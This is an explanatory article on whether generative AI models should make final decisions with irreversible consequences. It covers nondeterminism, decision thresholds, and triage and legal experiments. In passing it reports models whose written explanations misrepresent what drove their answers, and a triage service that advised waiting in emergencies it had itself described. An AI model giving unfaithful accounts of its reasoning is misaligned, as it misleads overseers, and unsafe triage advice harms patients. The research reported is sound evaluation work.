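# Whether generative AI models can make final decisions when the consequences cannot be undone

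## The question: advice, final decisions and actions that cannot be undone

Generative AI models learn patterns from large collections of text, images or other data and produce new material of the same kind. The best known are language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT. People first used them to draft and summarise text. Organisations now also connect them to software that places orders, moves money or changes official records, so they must settle whether a model should ever make the final decision when a mistake would be serious and hard to correct.

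Suppose a patient's blood-pressure tablets are about to run out. At one clinic, a language model reads the patient's record and suggests a renewal to the doctor, who reviews it and decides whether to sign. At another clinic, the same model reads the same record and sends the renewal straight to the pharmacy, an arrangement that the US state of Utah has put on trial. The model's output may be identical in both clinics. If the renewal is a mistake, the doctor at the first clinic can reject it in a minute if she notices, but the patient at the second could take tablets that should not have been renewed.

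### How a language model produces an answer

Developers first train a model to predict text. They split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. When the token that actually came next had a low probability, the training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, calls this stage pre-training and says it uses billions or trillions of examples. The model learns to estimate how text tends to continue, so a plausible output is one that fits the patterns it learned. Such an output will often be true, since a lot of what people write is true, but pre-training includes no step that checks whether it is.

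The model supplies only probabilities, and a separate step turns them into text. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes that step as a weighted random choice in which the software draws a token, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the model is filling in a dose and gives 60% to 10 mg, 30% to 20 mg and 10% to 40 mg. At temperature 1, the software draws the doses at those rates. At 0.5, the rates become roughly 78%, 20% and 2%. At zero, the software picks 10 mg every time.

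The common complaint that these models "only optimise plausibility" is now partly out of date, because it roughly describes pre-training alone. After pre-training, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a person or program scores them, and training shifts the probabilities towards answers that scored well. This maximises the average reward over text that the model itself produces, rather than the probability of text that somebody wrote. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes rewards based on human preferences from "verifiable" rewards, where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or code. A model trained this way can favour an answer that hardly anyone would have written, if answers like it earned reward. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad,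 which is hard to explain as imitation of typical text.

How much this helps with a prescription depends on what the reward measured. People can prefer a well-written answer that is wrong, which is one reason models still hallucinate, or present false statements as fact. Automatic checks need a known correct answer, and most consequential decisions don't have one. A blood test may show months later whether it was right to renew the tablets, or nobody may ever find out. Some of the reasoning ability that a model gains from mathematics presumably carries over to medicine, but no reward in its training was based on this patient's outcome.

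### Repeatable answers and correct answers

*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that random sampling disqualifies a model from decisions such as allocating capital or setting a financial reserve. The answer has to be the same tomorrow, and an independent party has to be able to reconstruct it from the same inputs. Setting the temperature to zero would seem to meet the first requirement.

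In practice, a model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traces this remaining variation to rounding. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions matters: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch changes the order in which it adds. The answer a patient gets can therefore depend on how busy the server was. The company ran one large model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions, according to *GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing models for cultural values. When it used routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 were identical. *GYROval* estimates that running a model this way reduces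 a server's throughput by roughly 33%. Repeatability is therefore an engineering problem with a known fix, and this part of the objection is weaker than it looks.

Removing the randomness makes the system always give its most likely answer, which helps only when that answer is correct. In the dose example, if 20 mg is right, sampling at temperature 1 gives the right dose three times in ten, and temperature zero never does. If 10 mg is right, temperature zero gives the right dose every time.

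A model can place different medical orders when it is given the same task and the same patient's records. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave two small models 50 tasks, such as recording an observation or requesting a service, in a test environment with real patients' records stripped of identifying details. They ran each task five times with identical inputs. At a temperature of 0.7, the larger model placed an order in at least one run of 43 tasks, and the orders differed between runs in all 43. In 28 of those tasks, the clinical content differed (a code, a recorded value, a drug or a dose). At a temperature of 0.05, the model placed orders in only 21 tasks, and they differed in 11. For the smaller model, lowering the temperature reduced the tasks with differing orders from 10 out of 20 to 3 out of 20.

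The share of runs that passed rose only from 30% to 31% for the smaller model and from 18% to 22% for the larger one. Both were mostly wrong at either setting, and the lower temperature made their errors more consistent. These models were far behind what a hospital could buy today, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge that a leading model might show none of this instability. They found no task that a model passed on every run while changing the clinical content of its order.

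A stronger model can also make repeatable but poor judgments. In *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether a rewritten program still behaved like the original. It did worse at temperature zero, which makes answers more repeatable, than at its default setting. At temperature zero, it was right on 58.5% of the programs whose behaviour had changed, and it passed 15 of them as unchanged. This was one extra run on one benchmark, so it can't show that temperature zero generally makes judgments worse.

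Repeatability is still useful because an auditor can rerun the case and see what the clinic saw, but showing that the answer was right requires other evidence.

### Where advice stops

Three terms help describe the difference between the two clinics. *Advice* is an output that another party can reject before anything takes effect. A *final decision* is the choice after which an action goes ahead with no further independent judgment. The *commit point* is the step at which the action takes effect and becomes impossible or difficult to undo.

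When the doctor signs the renewal, the model has given advice and she has made the final decision. When the model sends the renewal itself, its decision is final if the pharmacy fills whatever arrives, but not if a pharmacist first reviews it independently and can refuse it. The commit point for the patient's body comes later, when he swallows the tablet, and until then someone can call and tell him not to take it. A final decision made two days before the commit point is much safer than one with no gap, even if the same model makes both.

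Software can also be wrong about whether it has passed the commit point. In the experiment with patient records, the test environment reported success for any order in a readable format. Some of those orders had gone to an address that the real record server rejects, which Bellibatlu and colleagues confirmed by sending one to that address on the real server. An agent (a model connected to tools that let it act) would have continued as if the order existed.

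Whether a model advises or decides depends on what people do with its output, whatever the process is called. If a doctor signs two hundred suggestions in a row without opening a record, the model is deciding in practice, even though she can reject any of them on paper. The tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough is usually called automation bias, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites early evidence that reliance on AI tools encourages it. As a remedy, lawyers ask for meaningful human involvement, which means review by a person who has the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome.

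*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives designers a framework for choosing which functions to automate, and how far. It has four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation*, a review of tools that check a patient's medicines on admission to hospital, applies these stages to a task close to the renewal. Compiling the list of medicines is gathering information, spotting discrepancies is analysing it, deciding what to do about them is choosing an action, and updating the list or telling the care team is carrying the action out.

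A designer can set the degree of automation separately at each stage of a decision. *Algorithms in the court*, a survey study of how fair people find automation in judges' work, uses a scale from manual to fully automated for each stage. At the top level for gathering information, the computer collects, filters and ranks the material without displaying any of it. The judge still makes the final decision, but she bases it on a selection she can't inspect. Having a person make the final decision protects less than it seems to if she can't see the earlier stages.

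*Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026), which studies how to pay AI advisers for their reports, adds another separation, between making a choice and evaluating it. Advisers inform a principal (the party they advise), who chooses and may reject their recommendations, and an institution then evaluates the advice. A language model can do all three in a single prompt, which makes it hard to audit who caused what. Della Penna's rule is that a report may serve as evidence but "must not write its own answer key". At the second clinic, this rule would bar the model that sent the renewal from also writing the review finding that the renewal was appropriate.

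The name given to a model's role does not reliably show whether the model advises or makes the final decision. *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) reviews 113 papers on language models in human decision-making and identifies 17 roles, including judge, explainer and second opinion. The "second opinion" role includes set-ups in which the model goes first and separates straightforward cases from those that need a person. If nobody then reviews the straightforward cases, the model has made the final decision on each of them. In chemistry, *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) uses a stricter definition, calling a system advisory only if a human selects and executes all actions.

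A model's skill also does not settle who should decide. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a framework written inside a large company, uses separate scales to rate what an agent can do and what it may do alone. The capability rating informs the permission but does not determine it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) recommends its lowest level, where the user drives the work and the agent acts only when asked, for high-stakes expert tasks in which errors are costly and accountability matters. Under either scheme, a clinic could accept that a model chooses prescription renewals better than its doctors do and still not authorize it to send them.

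### Kinds of irreversibility

Some actions are physically irreversible, such as a collision or a dose of a drug that the patient has absorbed. Others are legally final. People could restore the earlier state, but the rules forbid reopening the matter, as when the deadline for an appeal has passed. People can reverse other actions, but only with a lot of time or money, as when recovering a payment takes months of litigation. These categories overlap. For example, a court can restore a cancelled grant, but the research team may have broken up by then.

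Only a check before the action becomes irreversible can protect against physical harm. If a mistake can be reversed but doing so is expensive, detecting it quickly may be enough, provided that someone other than the victim pays for the repair. However, a model that makes ten thousand reversible mistakes in an afternoon may do more damage than anyone has the staff to reverse.

Doing nothing can also cause harm that cannot be undone. A patient who runs out of blood-pressure tablets may have a stroke while waiting for a renewal. Refusing to act is therefore not always the safe choice. The decision threshold, the probability above which acting is better than not acting, depends on how harmful a wrong action would be compared with a wrong refusal.

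### The case for each side

The argument for letting models decide is that they may make fewer serious errors than the people who decide now. A doctor who reaches the renewals at the end of a long day is slow and sometimes wrong. She may disagree with a colleague about the same record, or with her own judgment of a week earlier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, drawing on evidence up to December 2025, reports that AI systems can diagnose more accurately than physicians in some simulated settings. A clinic can also test a model on thousands of old cases and count its errors before using it on patients, which it can't do with a doctor. Adding a human reviewer can make the results worse if the reviewer overrules a more accurate model. If the model would make fewer serious errors on the cases it will be used for, requiring a doctor's signature harms some patients for the sake of procedure.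 This argument depends on accurate error counts and doesn't require the model to understand anything.

Opponents can accept all of that and still ask how anyone knows which cases the model will meet. The same *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls AI capabilities "jagged", because models fail at some basic tasks while succeeding at hard ones, and finds that tests before deployment don't reliably predict performance in real use. It judges the diagnostic systems too unreliable and inconsistent for real clinical work. A model may answer a case unlike any in its training as fluently as a familiar one, whereas a doctor will often notice that she doesn't know enough and ask someone. A flaw in a model that a thousand clinics share can also harm patients in all of them on the same day, while one doctor's bad habit harms only her own patients. The model can't be held responsible for the result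 either, since it has no licence to lose and no money to pay damages. Its account of its own reasoning may also be wrong. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* cites experiments in which models' written explanations misrepresented what had driven their answers. The clinic or the developer could accept liability and pay compensation instead, but that works much better for a lost payment than for a patient already injured by the wrong dose.

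## An emergency triage experiment: estimating risk and choosing what to do

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a service that answers the public's health questions, including whether symptoms need urgent attention. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026) tested the service on 60 vignettes, short patient descriptions written by clinicians, with 16 versions of each that varied details such as the patient's race and sex. When physicians agreed that a case was an emergency, the service recommended emergency care only 48% of the time. For some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, it recommended being seen within a day or two.

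The model sometimes gave the wrong advice even when it described the emergency correctly. Digital Health Insights recounts a case of early respiratory failure in which the service's written explanation set out the danger but its advice was still to wait. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) therefore used the same vignettes to ask models separately how likely an emergency was and what the patient should do.

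### Asking for the risk and the choice separately

The experiment tested six models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5-mini, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Sonnet 5, and the Pro and Flash versions of DeepSeek V4. Each model ran at three settings that control how much it reasons before answering. One prompt described the patient and asked for the probability that the patient needed emergency care now, without mentioning costs or actions. A second prompt, in a fresh conversation, asked for a yes-or-no answer on whether to go to the emergency department. Further prompts added a cost for each kind of error, such as 10 for a missed emergency and 1 for an unnecessary visit, and told the model to minimise the expected cost. The seven cost ratios ranged from 1:100 to 100:1.

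The main analysis used 576 case versions, of which 64 were emergencies. It left out 384 borderline versions, in which physicians wanted urgent attention but weren't sure it had to be in an emergency department. A second analysis counted those as emergencies and added 288 textbook cases, for a total of 1,248.

All the models ranked patients well. Ranking is usually scored by the chance that a randomly chosen emergency gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. In the main analysis, the models scored between 95% and 99%, including GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health. In the larger set, which includes borderline cases, they scored between 88% and 94% at the high reasoning setting.

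Their choices differed much more. When the prompt didn't say how bad each kind of error was, the other model families caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies and sent in 12% to 28% of the patients who didn't need to go. ChatGPT Health had caught 48% and sent in about 10%. When the prompt said a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the share of emergencies that GPT-5-mini caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary visits.

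Yamin and colleagues conclude that much of the under-triage came from an unstated preference against sending people in. The last result only partly fits that explanation. A model that only refers patients more readily should send in more people both with and without emergencies. If it catches more emergencies without raising more false alarms, it was also using its own estimates poorly before. They acknowledge a similar problem in ChatGPT Health, which caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed at the same false-alarm rate. They couldn't examine the service because that version is no longer available and OpenAI has not disclosed its instructions.

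The main result also rests on only four clinical stories, each written in 16 versions to produce 64 emergencies. The larger set, with 640 emergencies, is better evidence that the pattern is general, although its labels are less certain. Vignettes also give the model the relevant facts, which a frightened person may leave out.

### The decision threshold

To derive a choice from a probability, let p be the probability that the patient has an emergency, C_miss the loss from keeping a patient with an emergency at home, and C_false the loss from sending in a patient who didn't need to go. Correct choices add no loss.

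Sending the patient in is a mistake only if there is no emergency, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. Keeping the patient at home is a mistake only if there is one, so its expected cost is p × C_miss. Sending is better when

(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss,

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. It depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so someone has to decide how many unnecessary visits are as bad as one missed emergency, but doesn't have to put a price on a life.

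If a patient has a 10% risk of an emergency, and a missed emergency is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the patient should go in because the risk is above the threshold of 1/21, or about 4.8%. Counting a false alarm as 1 unit of harm, sending the patient in has an expected harm of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, while waiting has an expected harm of 0.1 × 20 = 2. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50% and the patient should stay at home, because the expected harm of waiting falls to 0.1.

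| A missed emergency costs | Threshold | Patient at 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| the same as a false alarm | 50% | stays at home |
| 5 times as much | 16.7% | stays at home |
| 10 times as much | 9.1% | goes in |
| 20 times as much | 4.8% | goes in |
| 100 times as much | 1.0% | goes in |

Irreversible harm changes the threshold for acting by making a miss or a false alarm worse. It lowers the threshold when waiting risks the harm, as in triage, and raises it when the action itself would cause the harm, as with a payment that can't be recovered. The same calculation applies to a clinic that lets a model renew prescriptions, where a wrong renewal is the false alarm and an untreated patient is the miss. The formula assumes only two options, but a nurse who can call the patient back in an hour has a third, which may be better than either.

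### Why a good estimate can lead to a bad choice

Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated, so that of 1,000 patients to whom it gives a 10% risk of an emergency, 100 have one. If the software sends in only patients whose risk is above 50%, all 100 stay at home. If a missed emergency counts as 20 units of harm and an unnecessary visit as 1, keeping these 1,000 patients at home does 2,000 units of harm, while sending them all in would do 900. The 50% threshold therefore does more than twice as much harm as sending everyone in, even though the model's probabilities are correct.

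Medical data cannot settle the ratio, because choosing it requires a judgment about what matters. A crowded city emergency department and a remote clinic could reasonably choose different ratios. A model that answers yes or no without being given a ratio still uses one implicitly. Yamin and colleagues recovered it by finding the threshold that best reproduced the model's choices from its own probabilities. Across the 18 configurations, the recovered ratios ranged from moderately to strongly weighted towards safety, and they changed with the reasoning setting. A hospital could therefore change its policy on missed emergencies unintentionally, by adjusting a setting that appears to control only speed.

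A poorly calibrated model can still make good choices. Most of the configurations had excellent rankings but badly calibrated probabilities. If a model consistently reports half the true risk, halving the threshold sends in the same patients as accurate estimates would. Yamin and colleagues suggest that clinicians review a modest sample of local cases and state the ratio they want. Software can then find the cut-off that would have produced the lowest loss on those cases. This works as long as the model's estimates keep the same relation to real risk, so someone has to recheck the cut-off when the patients or the model change.

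### The same odds in different words

Under the threshold rule, only the probability of success and the severity of the consequences can change a choice. A "60% chance of success" and a "40% chance of not succeeding" describe the same odds, so they should lead to the same advice. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, tested this with 240 invented scenarios from healthcare, finance, education and careers, and consumer law. They wrote each scenario with four probabilities of success (20%, 40%, 60% and 80%) and three wordings (neutral, stressing the gain and stressing the loss). They gave the resulting 2,880 prompts to seven models, from the older GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and required each to recommend yes, no or uncertain.

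Switching from the gain wording to the loss wording changed the recommendation in 32.4% of comparisons. The rate was 63% for GPT-4o-mini and between 22% and 33% for the other six models. Reversals between yes and no were rare, at 0.63%. The most common change was from "uncertain" under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording.

A person reading the advice might ignore that difference. But in an automated system, "uncertain" is the natural trigger for human review, so the phrasing of a referral letter could determine whether anyone looks at the case.

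Random variation doesn't explain the result. In a follow-up with three models and more conversational prompts, repeated runs of the same wording disagreed 7.1% of the time, while runs with opposite wordings disagreed 34.3% of the time. Putting both probabilities into every prompt cut disagreement between opposite wordings to 6.7%, about the same as between repeated runs. Telling the model to work out both probabilities itself and base its advice on them only cut it to 22.8%. Zhang and colleagues measured only consistency. Most of their scenarios have no agreed right answer, so a model could be consistent and still give bad advice.

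### Training a model to act on its own estimates

Small models that an organisation can run on its own computers have a more basic problem. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested six of them in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, with between about 2 and 12 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They drew 200 cases from 20 public datasets in fields such as finance, medicine and equipment failure. For each case, they first asked for a probability five times, without mentioning a decision, and averaged the answers. Then they kept the evidence fixed and presented a decision with five pairs of costs, described in eight ways.

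In one case, a student has passed none of nine first-year courses. Unneeded academic support would cost 100, and failing to support a student who then drops out would cost 1,000, so the threshold for offering support is a dropout risk of 100/1,100, or 9.1%. The prompts included the costs but not the threshold.

When the models answered without writing out their reasoning, between a quarter and a half of each model's decisions contradicted the probability it gave in the same reply. Adding error costs also shifted the probabilities by roughly 16 to 24 percentage points beyond sampling noise, even though the cost of an error doesn't affect whether the student will drop out.

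The researchers then trained each model on its own earlier probability, paired with the action the formula prescribes for it. For the three stronger models, training on worked calculations cut contradictions to under 2% on the kinds of description included in training. When training left out a whole class of description, such as bets and trades, models trained to answer directly still produced contradictions in 16% to 43% of cases.

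The researchers also replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence of similar length. Without both costs, no choice is justified, and the right response is to name what is missing. When untrained models answered directly, they identified the situation correctly in only 11% to 43% of cases. Training raised this to between 85% and 99.7%. Models trained for both tasks at once got worse at deciding the complete cases, so the researchers split the work between two models. One checked whether both costs were there, and the second made a decision only if they were. Five of the six pairs got 88% to 99% of cases right from start to finish.

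"Right" here means consistent with the model's own probability. The training never used the student's actual outcome, so it could not improve the model's risk estimates. If the model gives a real emergency a 1% risk, it will keep that patient at home more reliably after this training.

### A separate component for the probability

Another approach takes the choice away from the text-writing model. In September 2026 TypeSafe AI launched Jev, which it calls a "System One" model after the psychologists' term for fast, automatic thinking. Jev takes a description of a situation and a fixed set of questions, and returns a probability for each permitted answer rather than text. Ordinary software then applies the thresholds.

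*Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version that an organisation trains for its own decisions and runs on its own machines. The paper's example is a public legal office that receives letters from courts. For each letter, the model answers set questions: which unit should handle it, what type of response it requires, and whether a court has granted an injunction against the institution. Whenever the model picks from a list, the options include "None of these". If the top probability falls below a cut-off, the letter goes to a person. The designers set the cut-off so that the model handles as many letters as possible while keeping its error rate under a target. A written rule then combines the answers into an urgency level. For example, an injunction means at least level 3. The value judgment is in that rule, which a lawyer can read and change.

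The model also avoids some of the instability seen in chatbots. It processes the options separately before comparing them, so their order can't affect the result. Antunes and colleagues found that an untrained text-generating model changed 41% of its answers when they shuffled the options.

It is less clear how well this works in practice. A first model trained on real legal documents agreed with the office software's existing language-model classifier on 91.2% of 9,092 test documents. A much simpler word-counting method agreed on 90.2%, although it did far worse on rare document types. Neither figure measures accuracy, since the existing classifier can be wrong. Antunes and colleagues describe the model's legal outputs as recommendations to people.

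The approach depends on the probabilities, and two evaluations of the same version of Jev reached different conclusions about them. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) ran it on 37 datasets and found that its probabilities for multiple-choice questions were well calibrated. Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026), in *TypedBench*, wrote new test items whose correct answers follow from a stated rule, and found calibration errors on almost every question. On most of them Jev was underconfident, meaning that it was right more often than its probabilities implied. Rewording one rule changed its accuracy by 24 percentage points. The second test is closer to how a buyer would use Jev, which is to write a new rule and expect the model to follow it. However, its texts come from templates and are tidier than real letters and emails.

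Underconfidence does the most damage where errors are serious. Sharma and colleagues had Jev screen 500 emails for phishing, with a missed attack counted as 20 times as bad as a false alarm, which gives the same 4.8% threshold as in the triage example. Jev gave nearly all the legitimate emails a probability above that threshold, and the rule flagged 498 of the 500. On support tickets, where ranking a ticket too low was counted as twice as bad as ranking it too high, choosing by Jev's probabilities led to a loss of 2,300 units per 10,000 decisions, compared with 1,080 for simply taking its top answer. When missing something is much worse than a false alarm, the threshold falls to a few percent. The decision then depends on whether the risk is estimated at 1% or 6%, and an error of that size is easy to overlook in an average calibration score.

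### Is it enough to state the costs in the prompt?

This machinery would be unnecessary if a hospital could write "a missed emergency is twenty times as bad as a false alarm" in the prompt and rely on the model to comply. The triage study is the best evidence that this could work. GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning on followed the stated ratio closely across most of the range, and GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. The two Claude models shifted in the right direction but by less than the stated ratio required, especially at extreme ratios. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely responded when reasoning was off.

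Models have done much worse in quiz experiments. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models answer or decline hard questions. A right answer earned one point, declining earned none, and a wrong answer incurred a stated penalty. At a penalty of 100, answering makes sense only above 99% confidence, but the models almost never declined, whatever the penalty. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) had already called leading models "effectively penalty-blind" to such prompts, and found that training with penalties changed their behaviour. When Wang and colleagues instead had software decide whether to answer, based on each model's stated confidence and the penalty, every model's score improved on the hardest set of questions. Even then, all ten models were so overconfident that they averaged below zero at high penalties, and declining every question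 would have scored better.

A rise in caution can also be misleading. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models. With a stated threshold of 75%, adding a line that told the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. With that line included, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the share by less than one percentage point. The models were responding to the option to abstain and hardly at all to the threshold, so they would have looked very careful to an evaluator who tested only one threshold.

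GPT-5-mini followed cost ratios in triage with reasoning on but ignored penalties in the quizzes. The tasks probably explain part of the difference. In triage, the model estimates a probability about the patient, and yes and no are both ordinary answers. In a quiz, it has to withhold an answer when it doubts its own correctness, and its training may have rewarded guessing. Stating the cost ratio is therefore worth doing, and with a capable model it may be most of what is needed, but a hospital can't assume that it has worked. The hospital can check by running the same cases under several ratios and seeing whether the referrals change as they should.

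When software applies the threshold, raising it can never increase the number of cases in which the system acts. But the probabilities must still be reliable on the cases the system will meet. When Moon tuned such a threshold on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, it scored worse at a 75% threshold than the simple "I abstain" line. For rare and irreversible harms, the reviewed cases needed for tuning may not exist. If a harm occurs once in 1,000 cases, a sample of 500 has about a 61% chance of containing none, and a clinic with a sample like that cannot tell whether its cut-off would have caught one.

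## GPT-5 and federal judges deciding the same case

A court ruling is harder to grade than a triage decision because later events can show whether a patient sent home had an emergency, but not which state's law should have governed a lawsuit. Two experiments avoid this problem by using test cases in which researchers controlled what the law required. US federal judges had already decided both cases, so the researchers could give language models the same cases and compare their decisions with the judges'.

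### A war-crimes appeal

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026; first posted in January 2025) used an appeal modelled on the case of Momčilo Perišić, who led the Yugoslav army's general staff. An international tribunal convicted him of aiding war crimes by Bosnian Serb forces, but its appeals chamber overturned the conviction because prosecutors had not shown that he directed his support specifically towards the crimes. The legal question in the experiment was whether the law requires such "specific direction".

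In a study published in 2016, Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave this appeal to 31 federal judges. Some judges received a precedent (an earlier ruling) that supported upholding the conviction, and the others received one that supported reversing it. They also varied the defendant, who was either a Croat who regretted the war and worked for reconciliation or a Serb who mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. The precedent was legally relevant, though not binding, while the defendant's later attitude was not supposed to affect the decision.

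The judges upheld the conviction 65% of the time when the precedent supported it and 86% of the time when it didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance in so small a group. The defendant's character had a clearer effect. The judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction when the defendant was unsympathetic. Posner and Saran ran OpenAI's GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four versions. GPT-4o upheld the conviction 98% of the time when the precedent supported it and about 76% of the time when it didn't, and the defendant's character made no significant difference.

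GPT-4o responded to precedent, but it still upheld three in four of the convictions that should have been reversed under the precedent. Posner and Saran suspect that the model leans towards upholding convictions because most real appeals fail. If they are right, it was giving the usual outcome of an appeal regardless of what this case required. The file was also too long for GPT-4o, so it had to work from its own summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the same settings, 24 of the 100 outcomes changed.

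The researchers also tried to make the model behave more like the judges. When they told it to take sympathy into account, it mentioned the defendant's good deeds but dismissed them. They then used the version of the case in which it had always upheld the conviction and told it to apply each of five legal philosophies in turn. One was legal realism, which holds that fairness and consequences, as well as rules, shape judges' decisions. The model wrote about the realities of modern warfare and upheld the conviction, as it did under the other four. The instruction changed the model's stated reasons but not its decision, which suggests that those reasons are a poor guide to why it decided as it did.

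Spamann and Klöhn had also tested 91 law students, who followed the precedent more than the judges did and ignored the defendant's character. GPT-4o's results were closer to the students'. Posner and Saran count this against the model, because nobody would replace judges with students. That inference is shaky because students could be better than judges at a one-hour exercise in applying precedent and much worse at the rest of a judge's job. The resemblance is also weaker in newer models. Gemini 3 Pro counts as "closer to students" only because its rate of upholding convictions differed from the students' by 33 percentage points on average and from the judges' by almost 60.

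### A car accident and two possible laws

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated the exercise with GPT-5, using a more ordinary case that Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. A passenger suffers severe injuries while her friend is driving. A court values her pain, disfigurement and similar losses at $750,000. Nebraska law would give her the full amount, while Kansas law at the time capped such damages at $250,000. The only question is which state's law applies.

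Which state's law applies depends on where the court sits. Wyoming's rule is to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota has a looser standard, under which courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took that to be the state where both people lived at the time. They also varied which person was more sympathetic, but this made no significant difference to the judges' decisions or GPT-5's.

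| Court in | Accident in | Both lived in | Correct law | Judges correct | GPT-5 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |

GPT-5 reached the expected answer in all 200 runs, and the judges did so in 32 of 61 cases, or 52%. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%. Older or smaller models ranged from 92% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 50% for Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 was right every time under South Dakota's standard and wrong every time under Wyoming's rule, apparently because it always chose the state where the two people lived. Testing it only on South Dakota cases would not have revealed these errors.

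### Were the judges wrong?

The simplest argument for using the model is equal treatment. Two passengers with the same injuries shouldn't receive $250,000 and $750,000 because their cases went to different judges. GPT-5 would have given both the same answer, which their lawyers could have predicted.

Legal realists can interpret the same results in the judges' favour. Posner and Saran note that the judges' departures from the law tended to go in one direction. The judges applied the cap in 31% of cases, while the law, as the experimenters saw it, required it in 46%. They had just read a gruesome account of the passenger's injuries, and may have thought it unjust to take away two-thirds of her damages. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps like this one. The Kansas Supreme Court did so in 2019, after the judges had taken part, ruling that the cap violated the right to a jury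 trial. With only 61 judges, though, the pattern in their departures could be due to chance.

Of the 29 judges whom the experiment counts as wrong, 26 were applying South Dakota's standard, which lists several factors to weigh. Posner and Saran doubt that this standard has a single right answer. One judge chose Kansas law because the accident, the car rental and the hospital treatment were all in Kansas, which is a respectable argument. To the extent that the standard allows more than one answer, GPT-5's perfect score measures agreement with the people who designed the test.

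Most of the departures were mistakes rather than uses of discretion. Fourteen of the 26 judges wrote that the two people lived in different states because one of them had moved after the accident, but the law looks at where they lived when it happened. If the other 12 judges are counted as correct, along with two in Wyoming who openly invoked a public policy exception, the judges' score rises from 52% to 75%, compared with 100% for GPT-5.

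The case for the departures has another weakness. None of the 17 judges who avoided the cap under South Dakota's standard mentioned it. If they avoided it to do justice, they didn't say so, and an appeal court can't review a reason that a judge leaves out. The Kansas Supreme Court gave its reasons in public, where other courts could follow or reject them. Still, a model that applied every rule as written would end the unexplained departures too, and if many courts used the same model, it would end them in all those courts at once, which would be a real loss where the rule is bad.

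### How far one tidy problem reaches

The experiment removed much of what makes a lawsuit difficult. An earlier judge had already found the facts, so nobody had to work out whether a witness was lying. The file also contained lawyers' arguments for both sides and the full text of every authority they cited. The judges had only 50 minutes and no clerks, so they would probably do better in a real case.

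The result is good evidence that current models can apply written law to settled facts, but weak evidence about how often they would err across a court's caseload, because all 200 runs used versions of one case. Even for that case, zero errors in 200 independent runs is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.5%.

Real cases would make a more realistic test, but they have no answer key, and a model may have seen the published opinion in training. Most disputes also end without an opinion, so cases with published opinions are an unusual sample. Sentencing shows how hard it is to grade decisions without an answer key. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases of rape and violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' did. The study measured accuracy against the judges'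 average sentence, so a model that improved on the judges would have counted as less accurate.

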